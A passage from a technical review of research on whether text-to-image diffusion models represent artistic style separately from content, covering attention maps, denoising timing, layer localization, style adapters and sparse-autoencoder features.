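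| Movement | New Realism 0.39, Rococo 0.38 | Expressionism 0.09, Baroque 0.07 |

Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative average. Ferrara and colleagues also report that figurative movements tend to score higher than abstract ones, but Baroque painting, which is figurative, scored lowest, and Minimalism, which is abstract, scored a relatively high 0.35.

They suggest that when a subject appears often in an artist's work, the model may absorb it into the style. The clothed cow fits this well, since the region with high weight for "Rembrandt" includes some of the clothes. The idea fits less well when the subject is a person. Rembrandt's score was unusually positive there, and the team attributes this to his many self-portraits, which they say draw the weight of his name towards faces. But faces are part of people, so one would expect this to increase the overlap with "person", not reduce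 it.

### Should a style have a region of its own?

Ferrara and colleagues interpret separate regions as a sign that the model separates style from content. This is doubtful, because a style that is independent of content should apply to the whole picture. In their example of a giraffe in the style of Analytical Cubism, the subject's map covers the animal and the style's map covers most of the rest. If the style affected only that area, the result would be an ordinary giraffe in front of a Cubist background.

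The difference score can't tell these situations apart. Suppose that the style's mask covers the entire picture, that the masks of the minor words do too, and that the subject fills a fraction $c$ of it. The style then overlaps completely with each minor word, and the subject has an IoU of $c$ with each of them and with the style. This gives

$$\Delta=\frac{1+c}{2}-c=\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

$\Delta$ is 0.35 if the subject fills 30 per cent of the picture and 0.05 if it fills 90 per cent. The first value equals Dürer's average, even though the style here covers the whole subject. Real masks are messier, but the example shows that $\Delta$ can be high even when the style and subject regions overlap, and that a low score may partly reflect a large subject.

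Some of the separation also comes from how attention is calculated. The weights at each position add up to one, so a position with a high weight for "giraffe" has less left for "Cubism". The style can still reach the giraffe through self-attention, or through the text encoder, which can mix words before the picture forms. *Follow the Flow* (2025) tests the encoder's role in this by generating pictures from some of a prompt's token vectors while masking the others. In one example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican, so the weights for the other two tokens would carry no information about pelicans.

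Adding up all the weights can also hide differences between attention heads. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 heads. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, found that the 30 most relevant to animals outlined animals better than all 128 did, with an IoU of 0.78 against 0.75. The 30 least relevant scored 0.62. They tested only animals, which have a correct outline to compare the maps with. Rembrandt's style has no such outline, so we can't infer much about the maps' accuracy for painters' names from their accuracy for nouns.

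A more direct test would remove the painter's name and see which parts of the picture change. Tang and colleagues considered this kind of test, but in pilot experiments even minor changes to the input produced very different pictures. When they kept the layout fixed and changed only an adjective, the whole picture changed, not just the object the adjective described. They call this entanglement. It is a fault when an adjective is meant to describe one object, but users want a painter's name to affect the whole picture.

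The pictures are better evidence than the maps. When the prompt asked for a carrot in Raphael Kirchner's style, a woman appeared beside the carrot, which shows that his name can add content. If she stands well apart from the carrot, the masks for "carrot" and "Kirchner" may hardly overlap, and by that measure the picture would count as a clear case of separation.

### Changing the prompt partway through

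Because changing the prompt from the start alters so much, researchers have tried changing it after generation has begun. In *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate two pictures from the same starting noise, one with the prompt "a photo of person" and the other with "a photo of person with smile". The second picture showed a different person. When they used the first prompt for the first 30 per cent of the process and the second for the rest, the person from the first picture appeared with a smile.

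They call the smile a style, which is much broader than the manner in which a picture is made. But they also tried artistic styles, using a more flexible method that blends the two prompts at each step:

$$c_t=\lambda_t c^{(1)}+(1-\lambda_t)c^{(0)}.$$

Here $c^{(0)}$ is the vector for the neutral prompt, $c^{(1)}$ is the vector for the new one, and $\lambda_t$ sets the mixture at step $t$. A program adjusts the roughly 50 values of $\lambda_t$, one per step, to match the new description while keeping the picture close to the original. This method turned a castle into a child's drawing of the same castle, and the same $\lambda_t$ values then worked on a picture of another castle.

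Wu and colleagues' method also worked for anime, Renaissance and Pixar styles, and for sunsets, snow, wooden buildings, and making a person look young or male. It failed for hats, earrings, hair colour and cake toppings. It could therefore change many content attributes separately, as well as styles, and most of its failures involved small details. The timing of the prompt seems to distinguish broad changes from small ones better than it distinguishes style from content.

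### Does composition settle before style?

The clearest evidence for a division into stages comes from *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025). The researchers studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a small number of active features. From the features at the first step, they could roughly predict where objects would appear in the finished picture (an IoU of about 0.26), although the model's own estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognisable. By the middle of the process, the predictions had almost stopped improving.

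They then changed the features to see what each stage controls. In one test, they tried to move an object, such as a dog or a book, into a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they strengthened a feature across the whole picture to change its style. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to words associated with the feature, and used LPIPS to measure how much the picture changed overall.

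| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter (%) | Successful style edits (%) | Change in picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23 | 78 | 0.114 |

Tinaz and colleagues could control layout only at the early stage, judging by how often the object landed in the right quarter of the picture, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. Style edits made at that stage rearranged the scene without giving it the intended look. Edits at the middle stage changed the look and left objects in place, and edits at the final stage changed only minor textures. The researchers conclude that composition comes first and style later.

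The layout result is strong, but the style result is weaker than it looks in the table. Any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success, so the final stage reached 78 per cent with hardly any visible change in style. The comparison words were names of objects that often appear where the feature is active, so the test partly measured content. One of the three middle-stage "style" features corresponded to beaches with sea and sand, and it had the highest success rate, 96 per cent, compared with 94 for cartoons and 88 for paintings. The researchers chose the middle-stage features by looking at example pictures, then found early and final equivalents by matching their associated words. An early edit could therefore have failed because the matched feature was a poor equivalent.

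*Scheduled Style Injection* (Kulkarni, 2026), a study of style transfer, supports the same order. It builds on StyleID, which regenerates a photograph while replacing the keys and values in some self-attention layers with those of a painting. A number $\gamma$ sets how much of the photograph's own queries to keep, so a high $\gamma$ protects the content. The study compared lowering $\gamma$ from 0.75 to 0.375 during denoising with raising it from 0.375 to 0.75. Lowering it, which protects the content early and adds style later, gave better results in every comparison, and the main settings ranked the same on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. This is good evidence that early steps matter for layout, but weaker evidence about when style is settled in a picture made from a prompt alone, since here a photograph supplies the content.

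All of these models are U-Nets. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to behave similarly, but experiments on FLUX suggest otherwise. In *Style-Friendly SNR Sampler for Style-Driven Generation*, Choi, Shin and colleagues (2026) switched during generation between prompts with and without a style, such as "cartoon" or "detailed pen and ink drawing". Images mostly lost the style when the prompt left it out for only the first 10 per cent of steps, and mostly kept it when the prompt included it for only those steps. After those steps, the latent is still about 96 per cent noise, based on the noise level they report.

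They also found that adapters learn a style better when training concentrates on these high-noise steps. In a comparison using FLUX, people judged the pictures closer to the reference style 56 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the usual training schedule. But Choi and colleagues count layout and lighting as part of style, and one of their examples, a "minimalist flat round logo", specifies a composition as well as a way of drawing. Some of the features they found to settle early are therefore ones that Tinaz and colleagues would call composition.

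Definitions can't explain the whole disagreement, though. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) added concepts to the prompt at different steps in five generators, including U-Nets and transformers, and used a vision-language model to check whether each concept appeared. Style, which here meant broad categories such as sketch and painting, was among the first concepts to become fixed, along with weather, season and colour. Age and gender usually became fixed around the middle, and accessories later still. The order was similar in all five models, but FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which use flow matching, generally fixed concepts sooner.

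Switching the prompt affects every cross-attention layer, while Tinaz and colleagues edited features in only one block, at the narrowest part of the U-Net. They note that information can bypass this block through shortcuts in the network. So if a feature edit is too weak to impose a style early on, that doesn't prove the style is still undecided. Running both experiments on the same model, with the same styles, would help settle the question.

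In the newer models, layout seems to form as early as style. *CAST* (2026) reports that estimates of the finished picture already show the main layout after about 11 per cent of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent in FLUX.2-dev. Different parts of the content also form at different times. *ConceptWeaver* (2026) found that in flow models, structural phrases such as "riding a bike" dominate early, while the influence of subjects such as "panda" peaks in the middle.

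Other recent work on transformers examines timing but not style. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on whole sequences of denoising steps. In a transformer that generates pictures from class labels instead of prompts, they switched the label at one of three steps. The correct step could be identified from the autoencoder's features 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The labels name kinds of object, so the experiment doesn't show whether a change of style would take effect at different steps.

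If style and layout both form early, someone editing a picture has to balance changing the style against preserving the layout. *TRACE* (2026), a style-transfer method, starts from an intermediate noise level because earlier steps allow more change in style but risk altering the layout and the identity of objects, while late steps preserve the picture but leave little room for a new style. Sammani and colleagues measured a similar trade-off across 88 pairs of prompts covering many kinds of concept. The edited picture's CLIP similarity to the original was 0.93 when they switched prompts late enough that the new concept appeared only about 30 per cent of the time, and 0.77 when they switched early enough for it to appear 90 per cent of the time.

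## Is style held in particular layers?

Style could be held in particular layers of the network even if it has no particular region in the picture or stage in denoising. Researchers look for such layers by changing a few and observing how the picture changes, a method called localization. For style to be separable in representation, changing certain layers has to change the style and leave the content alone. Most studies have tested the first requirement much more carefully than the second.

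### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu and colleagues used causal tracing, which they adapted from research on language models. They first ran the generator on a prompt such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh" and saved every layer's activity at every step. In the second run, they added random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer followed that part of the prompt. The third run repeated the second, except that at every step they overwrote one layer's activity with the saved activity from the first run. If the style came back, they called that layer causal for style. They repeated the third run for each layer of Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

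The team measured the effect of a layer $\ell$ as

$$\left|S(x_\ell^{\text{restored}},c)-S(x^{\text{corrupted}},c)\right|,$$

where $S$ is the CLIP score between a picture and the original caption $c$. For style, they used 560 captions that combined 80 everyday objects with seven styles, including those of Monet, Picasso and Dalí. They used separate captions for objects, colours and actions. People judged a small sample of the pictures, and the team used those judgments to set the score at which a layer counted as causal.

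The causal layers were spread across the U-Net, with more in the expanding half, and different attributes depended on different sets of layers. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Most of the cross-attention layers made little difference, which is surprising because the prompt influences the image through cross-attention.

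The first self-attention layer comes closest in this study to being a layer for style alone, but copying its activity may only transfer the texture of a half-finished painting. Partway through the first run, the latent already contains some of Van Gogh's brushwork, and the first layers of the network process that latent at full resolution. The copied activity could therefore restore the style even if the layer had learned nothing about Van Gogh. This would also explain why the layer can restore a style but not a missing dog. Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. When they added noise to the vectors for the whole prompt, restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture. The text was no longer usable, so the information must have come from the copied activity.

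In the text encoder, the same procedure found only one causal location, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the relevant name. But this location was the same for styles, objects, colours and actions. An attribute can therefore have a precise location without being separate from other attributes.

### Withholding the artist's name from a few layers

Causal tracing worked less well on later models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found that only about 5 per cent of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net were causal. They found no strongly causal layers in the U-Net of DeepFloyd, an open generator that uses the T5 text encoder. Neither model had a single causal location in its text encoder.

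They therefore developed another method, LocoGen, which changes only the text that some layers receive. Most cross-attention layers get the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent layers get a prompt without the artist, such as "a painting". If the image no longer looks like Van Gogh's work, those few layers control the style.

To find them, the researchers move this window through the network one layer at a time. At each position they generate a set of pictures and use CLIP to score how well the pictures match the original prompt. They choose the position with the lowest score. They also look for the smallest window that lowers the score enough. Using only adjacent layers greatly shortens the search. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which give 68 windows of three adjacent layers but 54,740 ways to choose any three.

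| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | from layer 8 | from layer 6 | from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | from layer 8 | from layer 8 | from layer 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | from layer 45 | from layer 15 | from layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt |

The windows are two layers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Stable Diffusion XL, the style window is three layers wide and the object window is five. "Facts" here means prompts such as "British monarch", where the correct image depends on who holds the position.

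Stable Diffusion 1.5 looks the most promising for separability, since the two layers that control style are different from the two that control objects and facts. In Stable Diffusion XL, style and objects are 30 layers apart, but style and facts both start at layer 45. That layer can't be only for style, because changing a fact, such as which monarch is shown, changes the picture's content. In version 2.1, style and objects start at the same layer.

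DeepFloyd has no fixed layer for style. Researchers could remove Van Gogh's style at layer 12, but they had to start from layer 16 to remove Monet's. The layer also varied for facts, with the president of the United States at layer 12 and the British monarch at layer 6.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also tested OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney. Its locations matched those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the researchers suggest that a model's architecture affects the locations more than its training data does. This is weak evidence, because OpenJourney could have inherited the locations from the model whose weights it started from. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have similar U-Nets but different locations, which they think may be due to the models' different text encoders.

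### How much control do these layers have?

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair made with the LocoGen change and the other without it. For style, they rated how much the artist's style had decreased, from 1 (not removed) to 5 (maximally removed). Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report that 92.58 per cent of all ratings were above 1, and take this as confirmation that the layers control these attributes. But that figure includes ratings of 2, only one step above "not removed", and the full results are weaker for style than for any other attribute.

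| Rating | Style (%) | Objects (%) | Facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 90.28 | 92.22 | 100.00 |
| At least 3 | 63.61 | 81.11 | 95.83 |
| At least 4 | 37.50 | 62.22 | 86.67 |
| 5 | 13.89 | 39.44 | 59.17 |

Withholding the artist's name from these layers usually weakened the style but rarely removed it. The other layers still received the name, so they probably produced much of the style that remained.

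The search also doesn't separate style from content. A low CLIP score for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" could mean that the house has disappeared, not the style. The raters wouldn't necessarily have caught this, since for style they judged only whether the artist's style had decreased. So LocoGen shows that a few layers strongly influence style, but not that they influence only style.

The researchers then compared the activity of 1,280 neurons in the layers they had found in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts with and without an artist's name. They switched off the neurons that differed most. Switching off 50 weakened the style and switching off 100 weakened it further, but image quality also fell. The researchers suggest that these neurons also carry information about other attributes. If so, style and content are mixed even within the layers that control style.

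### Why do the two methods disagree about cross-attention?

Causal tracing found that most cross-attention layers were unimportant, while LocoGen found that a few of them control style. Both can be right because the methods measure different effects. Causal tracing measures an indirect effect, which is how much of the style one layer can restore when every other layer receives a corrupted artist name. LocoGen measures what its developers call a direct effect, which is how much the picture changes when a few layers receive different text and the rest receive the usual prompt.

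Suppose a network has three cross-attention layers, and Van Gogh's style appears only if at least two of them receive his name. Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, so the style never comes back and all three layers seem unimportant. LocoGen withholds the name from two adjacent layers, which leaves only one with the name, so the style disappears and those two layers seem to control it.

The methods also test different layers. LocoGen tests only cross-attention layers, so it couldn't have detected the self-attention layer that stood out in causal tracing, or any role for the layers that do local processing.

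Neither method shows where a style is stored. When a cross-attention layer receives "Van Gogh", it may add a detailed description of swirling brushstrokes to the activity that will become the picture, or little more than a label that later layers have learned to turn into those brushstrokes. Withholding the name would remove the style in either case. If the layers that LocoGen finds only pass on a label, editing them to remove a style would stop the name from working, but later layers could still produce the brushstrokes.

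### From four blocks to twelve in a diffusion transformer

Zarei and colleagues looked for styles in diffusion transformers. They tested 1,108 artists from WikiArt, many more than earlier studies, and wrote 20 prompts to find each style and another 30 to check the result.

Instead of trying every window of layers, they calculated how much the artist's name adds to the picture in each block. For text token $j$ and picture position $i$, the contribution is

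$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\left\lVert\sum_{h}a^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}W^{h}_{o}\right\rVert,$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ converts the result into the form the block passes on. An attention heatmap shows only $a$. This formula also includes the value, so a token that gets a lot of weight but has almost nothing to add will score low. The researchers averaged the contributions over positions, prompts and random starts, then ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a prompt that said "a painting" instead of naming the artist.

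Even within one model, only some styles have a fairly narrow location. PixArt-α has 28 blocks, and for about 80 per cent of artists, changing the prompt in only four of them was enough to remove the style, as judged by a cut-off on the CSD score. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about twelve, which is over 40 per cent of the network.

To see whether the kind of style matters, Zarei and colleagues grouped artists by the number of blocks needed and asked GPT-4o whether the artists in each group had anything in common. GPT-4o answered that abstract, simple styles tended to need fewer blocks and detailed, textured ones more. This fits Patrick Caulfield, whose flat areas of colour needed few blocks, and Monet, who needed many. But a pattern that a language model finds in a list of names is weak evidence, and the researchers describe the method as a lighter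 substitute for proper annotations of each style. The image generator might also have learned some artists more thoroughly than others, which could make their styles harder to remove. Picasso is some evidence against this, because he is about as famous as Van Gogh but needed fewer blocks.

The 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the cut-off. In a separate test, the team changed the prompt in six blocks, and the average CSD score fell only from 0.85 to 0.78. They also tried every window of six adjacent blocks, and the best one lowered the score to 0.77. Both scores are still close to 0.8, which CSD's developers took as a strong sign of a style in another generator, and a fall of 0.07 is little evidence that most of the style has gone.

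The study also covered celebrities, animals, landmarks, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. In FLUX, changing just two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened knowledge of copyrighted characters, while knowledge of animals was more spread out. SANA concentrates its knowledge in a few of its ten blocks. PixArt-α spreads it more widely, although some blocks are consistently among the most important. These blocks may be where text of any kind has the most influence. To show that a block is for style, the researchers would also need to show that it matters less for everything else.

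### What a separate attribute looks like

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, but for the words written inside a picture, such as those on a road sign, rather than for style. They generated a picture from one prompt while replacing the keys and values in one layer with those from another prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, a single layer out of 24 controlled which words appeared. DeepFloyd had one such layer out of 22, and Stable Diffusion XL had three out of 70.

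They then gave these layers a prompt with different words and a different scene. The words in the picture changed, but the scene stayed much closer to the original. In Stable Diffusion XL, they also compared changing the three layers with changing all 70.

| Layers changed | Match with the new words (0 to 1) | Similarity to the original picture (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
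| 70 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Changing three layers affected the words almost as much as changing all 70 and did much less damage to the picture. The match is low even with all 70 layers because this model is bad at spelling, but the comparison is still informative. Wording is separable in representation in this model by quite a demanding standard.

Staniszewski and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 does not hold the style of lettering in particular layers. They tried to switch text between handwritten, neon, graffiti and comic styles. The layer that controlled the words had no effect on their style, and no other single layer could change it. When they added layers one by one, starting with the most influential, they needed at least seven of the 24 before the style changed, and by then the background had changed significantly too. They conclude that the model has no layer-based separation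 between the style of the text and the rest of the picture.

This is the most direct evidence against a separate place for style, but lettering styles are not artists' styles, and some of the background change may be appropriate, since a neon sign lights up the wall behind it. The researchers also chose layers by their individual effects, so they could have missed a smaller group that works well together.

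Schaerf reports a more favourable result from a different experiment, in which a model generates two pictures in parallel and one layer's activity is copied from the first into the second at every step. In almost every model tested, some layers controlled structure, some content, and others surface details and colours. This division also appeared in transformers, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, but the layers' positions varied between models. In most models the content layers came before the surface layers, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they came after.

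The two results are compatible because Schaerf copied activity that already contained part of a picture, whereas Staniszewski and colleagues changed the text that a layer receives. A layer might therefore hold most of a picture's colour even if the words that determine the colour take effect in many other layers. Style also includes more than surface details and colours.

### Can one block carry a style on its own?

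A more practical test is to put a style into chosen layers and see whether anything else comes with it. Suppose a user supplies a watercolour of a cat as a reference and asks for a teapot in the same style. If a cat appears next to the teapot, that is what researchers call content leakage.

*InstantStyle* (Wang, Spinelli and colleagues, 2024) uses IP-Adapter, an existing tool that encodes a reference picture with CLIP and feeds the result into a generator through extra cross-attention. In Stable Diffusion XL, IP-Adapter normally feeds all 11 attention blocks, and the user then has to choose a strength for each reference picture. If the strength is too high, the picture's subject leaks into the new image, and if it is too low, the style is faint.

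Wang and colleagues tested the U-Net's blocks separately and found two that stood out. One, in the expanding half, captured colour, material and atmosphere, and the other, in the shrinking half, captured layout. Feeding the reference picture only into the first, the style block, greatly reduced leakage in their examples and removed the need to adjust the strength. They also trained an adapter from scratch on 4 million captioned pictures, updating only the style blocks, and got similar results.

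The location of this block agrees well with LocoGen. The network's 11 blocks contain, in order, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2 cross-attention layers, for a total of 70. If LocoGen numbers the layers in that order, the three that control style, starting at layer 45, are all inside the block that InstantStyle uses for style. The five that control objects, starting at layer 15, are all inside its layout block, and the three that control lettering are in the block after the style block. This agreement is striking because LocoGen removed an artist's name, while InstantStyle added features from a picture. It is the best evidence that any of these models has a location for style, though it comes from only one model.

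The style block carries only part of an artist's style, which also includes composition. Wang and colleagues' reference pictures included an animal standing like a person and a round paper cut. The pose and the round shape could both be part of the style, but reproducing them also required the layout block, and using both blocks caused leakage with some other pictures. The researchers say that people differ on whether layout counts as style.

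They also tried to remove the content before it reached the generator, by subtracting CLIP's vector for a description of the content, such as "balloons, white cat", from its vector for the reference picture. Stronger subtraction removed the balloons and the cat from the results. But the user has to describe the content and adjust the strength by hand, and the researchers preferred using the style block alone.

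All of this evidence consists of example pictures. Wang and colleagues say they didn't cherry-pick their results, but they don't report how often leakage occurs with or without their method. They describe their preference for the style block as subjective.

### Training a style into a block

*Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) separated the style and content of a single picture by training two adapters together, each a small correction to one block of Stable Diffusion XL. After training, one adapter mostly reproduces the picture's content and the other mostly reproduces its style. A user can keep the style adapter and combine it with a new subject.

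*Abstract-LoRA* (2026) extends this idea and shows why it helps to train more blocks than the user will need. It divides the U-Net into blocks for background, subject and style. When it trains on a style picture, the subject block learns what the picture shows, so the style block can learn how the picture looks without also learning its content. The method then omits the subject block's correction, because including it would bring back the picture's subject.

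B-LoRA doesn't fully separate style from content, however. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls B-LoRA's division coarse-grained and reports that it fails to recover the subject's unstylised appearance. Given a watercolour of a cat, for instance, the content correction can't produce an ordinary cat, because the content block has also learned some of the watercolour style. UnZipLoRA therefore spreads subject and style over more blocks and divides them more finely.

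Other methods take extra steps to separate style from content. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) first trains a content adapter on the style picture, then freezes it and trains a style adapter with a prompt that mentions only style. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) trains content and style on separate sets of layers and also marks which prompt words refer to content and which to style, so that each adapter learns from the right ones. These steps would be unnecessary if choosing the right blocks were enough.

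Researchers also disagree about which blocks to choose. *DuoLoRA* (2025) argues that B-LoRA's finding is very specific and may not generalise widely. It proposes a broader rule for Stable Diffusion XL, in which low-resolution layers mainly handle content and high-resolution layers mainly handle style. InstantStyle's style block works at the lowest resolution in the network, so by that rule it should mainly handle content. An adapter can learn a style in a block that had little effect on style before training, so success with one set of blocks doesn't prove that the original model stored its styles there.

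Leakage is hard to measure. *SplitFlux* (2025), which separates content and style in FLUX, compared its results with those of B-LoRA and UnZipLoRA using 40 pictures. It used CLIP and DINO to measure how similar each result was to its style and content references, and reports the best combination of the two. But leakage can raise similarity to the style reference. If the reference is a watercolour of a cat, a teapot with a cat beside it may well get a higher "style" score than a teapot alone. *SplitFlux* also had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, choose the best result for content and for style separately. This should help, although such models can also rely on subject matter when they judge style. Neither measure gives the proportion of pictures in which an unwanted subject appears. To find that, researchers would have to use references with obvious subjects, ask for something unrelated,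 and count how often the original subject appears.

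## Does the model have internal features for style?

Finding the style block in Stable Diffusion XL doesn't isolate any one style. Switching off individual neurons didn't either, and it lowered the quality of the picture. Many researchers now look instead for directions, which are fixed combinations of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

At each position in the picture, a layer's activity is a vector. In SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates an image in only one to four steps, this vector has 1,280 numbers. If each concept needed its own number, the layer could represent only 1,280 concepts. It can represent many more if each concept is a direction in the vector space, because thousands of directions can be almost at right angles. These directions still interfere slightly, so the layer can represent concepts this way only if few are active at once.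 Each neuron then contributes to many directions, which would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained several on SDXL Turbo. An encoder first turns the activity $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $s$, and a decoder then rebuilds the activity from them:

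$$s=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}})\big),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts the weights to make $\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$ small. The team's best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with at most 160 active at any position. Yeung and colleagues used a variant that keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some positions can use more features than others.

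Suppose the activity has only two numbers, and the features are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. If $h=(1.2,1.6)$, an encoder that takes the dot product of $h$ with each feature gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $k=1$ it keeps only the largest value, 2.0, and the decoder returns $2.0\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$, which is $h$. Rebuilding $h$ from the first two features would require both. If the third feature stood for watercolour, the 2.0 would measure how much watercolour was present at that position.

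Researchers can then turn a feature $f$ up or down by changing the activity to

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\beta\,s_f\,d_f,$$

where $s_f$ is the feature's strength and $d_f$ its direction. A value of $\beta=-1$ cancels the feature, and a positive value strengthens it.

Nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training refers to style. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the pictures that activate them most. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on diffusion transformers. One of them captured 99.97 per cent of the variation in the activity while using only 1.5 per cent of its features.

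### What the style block's features do

Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the four blocks of SDXL Turbo that affected pictures most. One was the block that InstantStyle uses for style, which users already called the "style" block. For a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, the most active features in this block included light, shadow, animal hair and glowing lights in the background. Turning a feature up and down often had opposite effects, such as shifting colours towards orange or blue. The changes mostly stayed within the region where the feature was active. In the "composition" block, by contrast, turning features down removed objects such as tents and strings of lights.

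The team also activated features one at a time with an empty prompt and used CLIP to compare the resulting images with the word "texture". The style block's features scored 0.20 on average, higher than the other three blocks' features (0.14 to 0.18) and photographs of real textures (0.18).

In another experiment, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect. They then took the features that differed most between the two generations and moved them from one into the other. Most of these features came from the style block when the prompts differed in style, colour, material or background, and from the block just before it when the prompts differed in objects or pose.

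These results fit the evidence from InstantStyle and LocoGen, but "surface" might be a better name for the block than "style", because a sloth's fur, the lights at a party and the background are all part of what a picture shows. The block could handle an artist's brushwork along with fur, bark and brick, without a separate feature for brushwork.

### Does a style feature work on any subject?

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and found a feature for anime style. Adding it changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person". A feature that represents style separately should work whatever the picture shows. Subtracting features worked in some cases, but it removed only small details and needed much more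 complex prompts.

Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related to it. If so, the anime feature can adjust an image that is already becoming a drawing, but can't turn a photograph into a drawing. They mainly studied one layer, about halfway through the model, so an earlier layer might contain a more general anime feature.

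Xu and colleagues ran a larger test on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, using ten styles that included Van Gogh, watercolour, pop art and ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints). They generated pictures of eight subjects, such as cats, trees and buildings, in each style. For each style, they then chose the one feature whose share of the total activity most exceeded its average share in the other nine styles. They adapted this rule from SAeUron, a method for removing styles. Finally, they rescaled the chosen feature during generation and used a classifier to judge how much of the style had disappeared.

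| | SANA-Sprint (%) | Nitro-1-PixArt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression with the style's own feature | 53.8 | 44.0 |
| Suppression with a feature for another style | 3.5 | 1.2 |

These figures come from settings that also had to preserve the subject and the other styles. They are good evidence that one feature can carry a substantial part of a style across subjects. But on this measure about half of the style remained, and Xu and colleagues report that results varied substantially between styles. They also kept only styles that their classifier could recognise reliably, which probably favoured distinctive ones. The test weakened styles that were already present, which may be easier than what Shabalin and colleagues tried to do with the anime feature.

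### How a transcoder traces a feature to its sources

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity but doesn't show how earlier features produced it. Part of the difficulty is that each block contains an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately, and its output isn't a simple sum of the effects of its inputs. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, got around this in FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$:

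$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. The transcoder also adjusts $x$ for the denoising step, because the activity changes a lot as the picture forms.

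To trace a feature, the team runs the model once on a prompt and replaces each MLP in the relevant blocks with its transcoder. They keep the attention weights and scaling factors from that run fixed. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so the value that determines whether the target feature is active becomes a sum:

$$h^*=b+\sum_i z_i\,w_i+e.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of an earlier feature, and $w_i$ is how much one unit of it raises or lowers the target. The constant $b$ is the sum of the fixed terms, and $e$ covers the transcoders' errors and the model's original inputs. If a feature for haze has a strength of 2 and each unit raises the target by 1.5, it contributes 3. The team repeats this for the most important sources to build a graph of features and their connections, then removes the weaker ones. One graph can take about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

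### What watercolour consists of in FLUX

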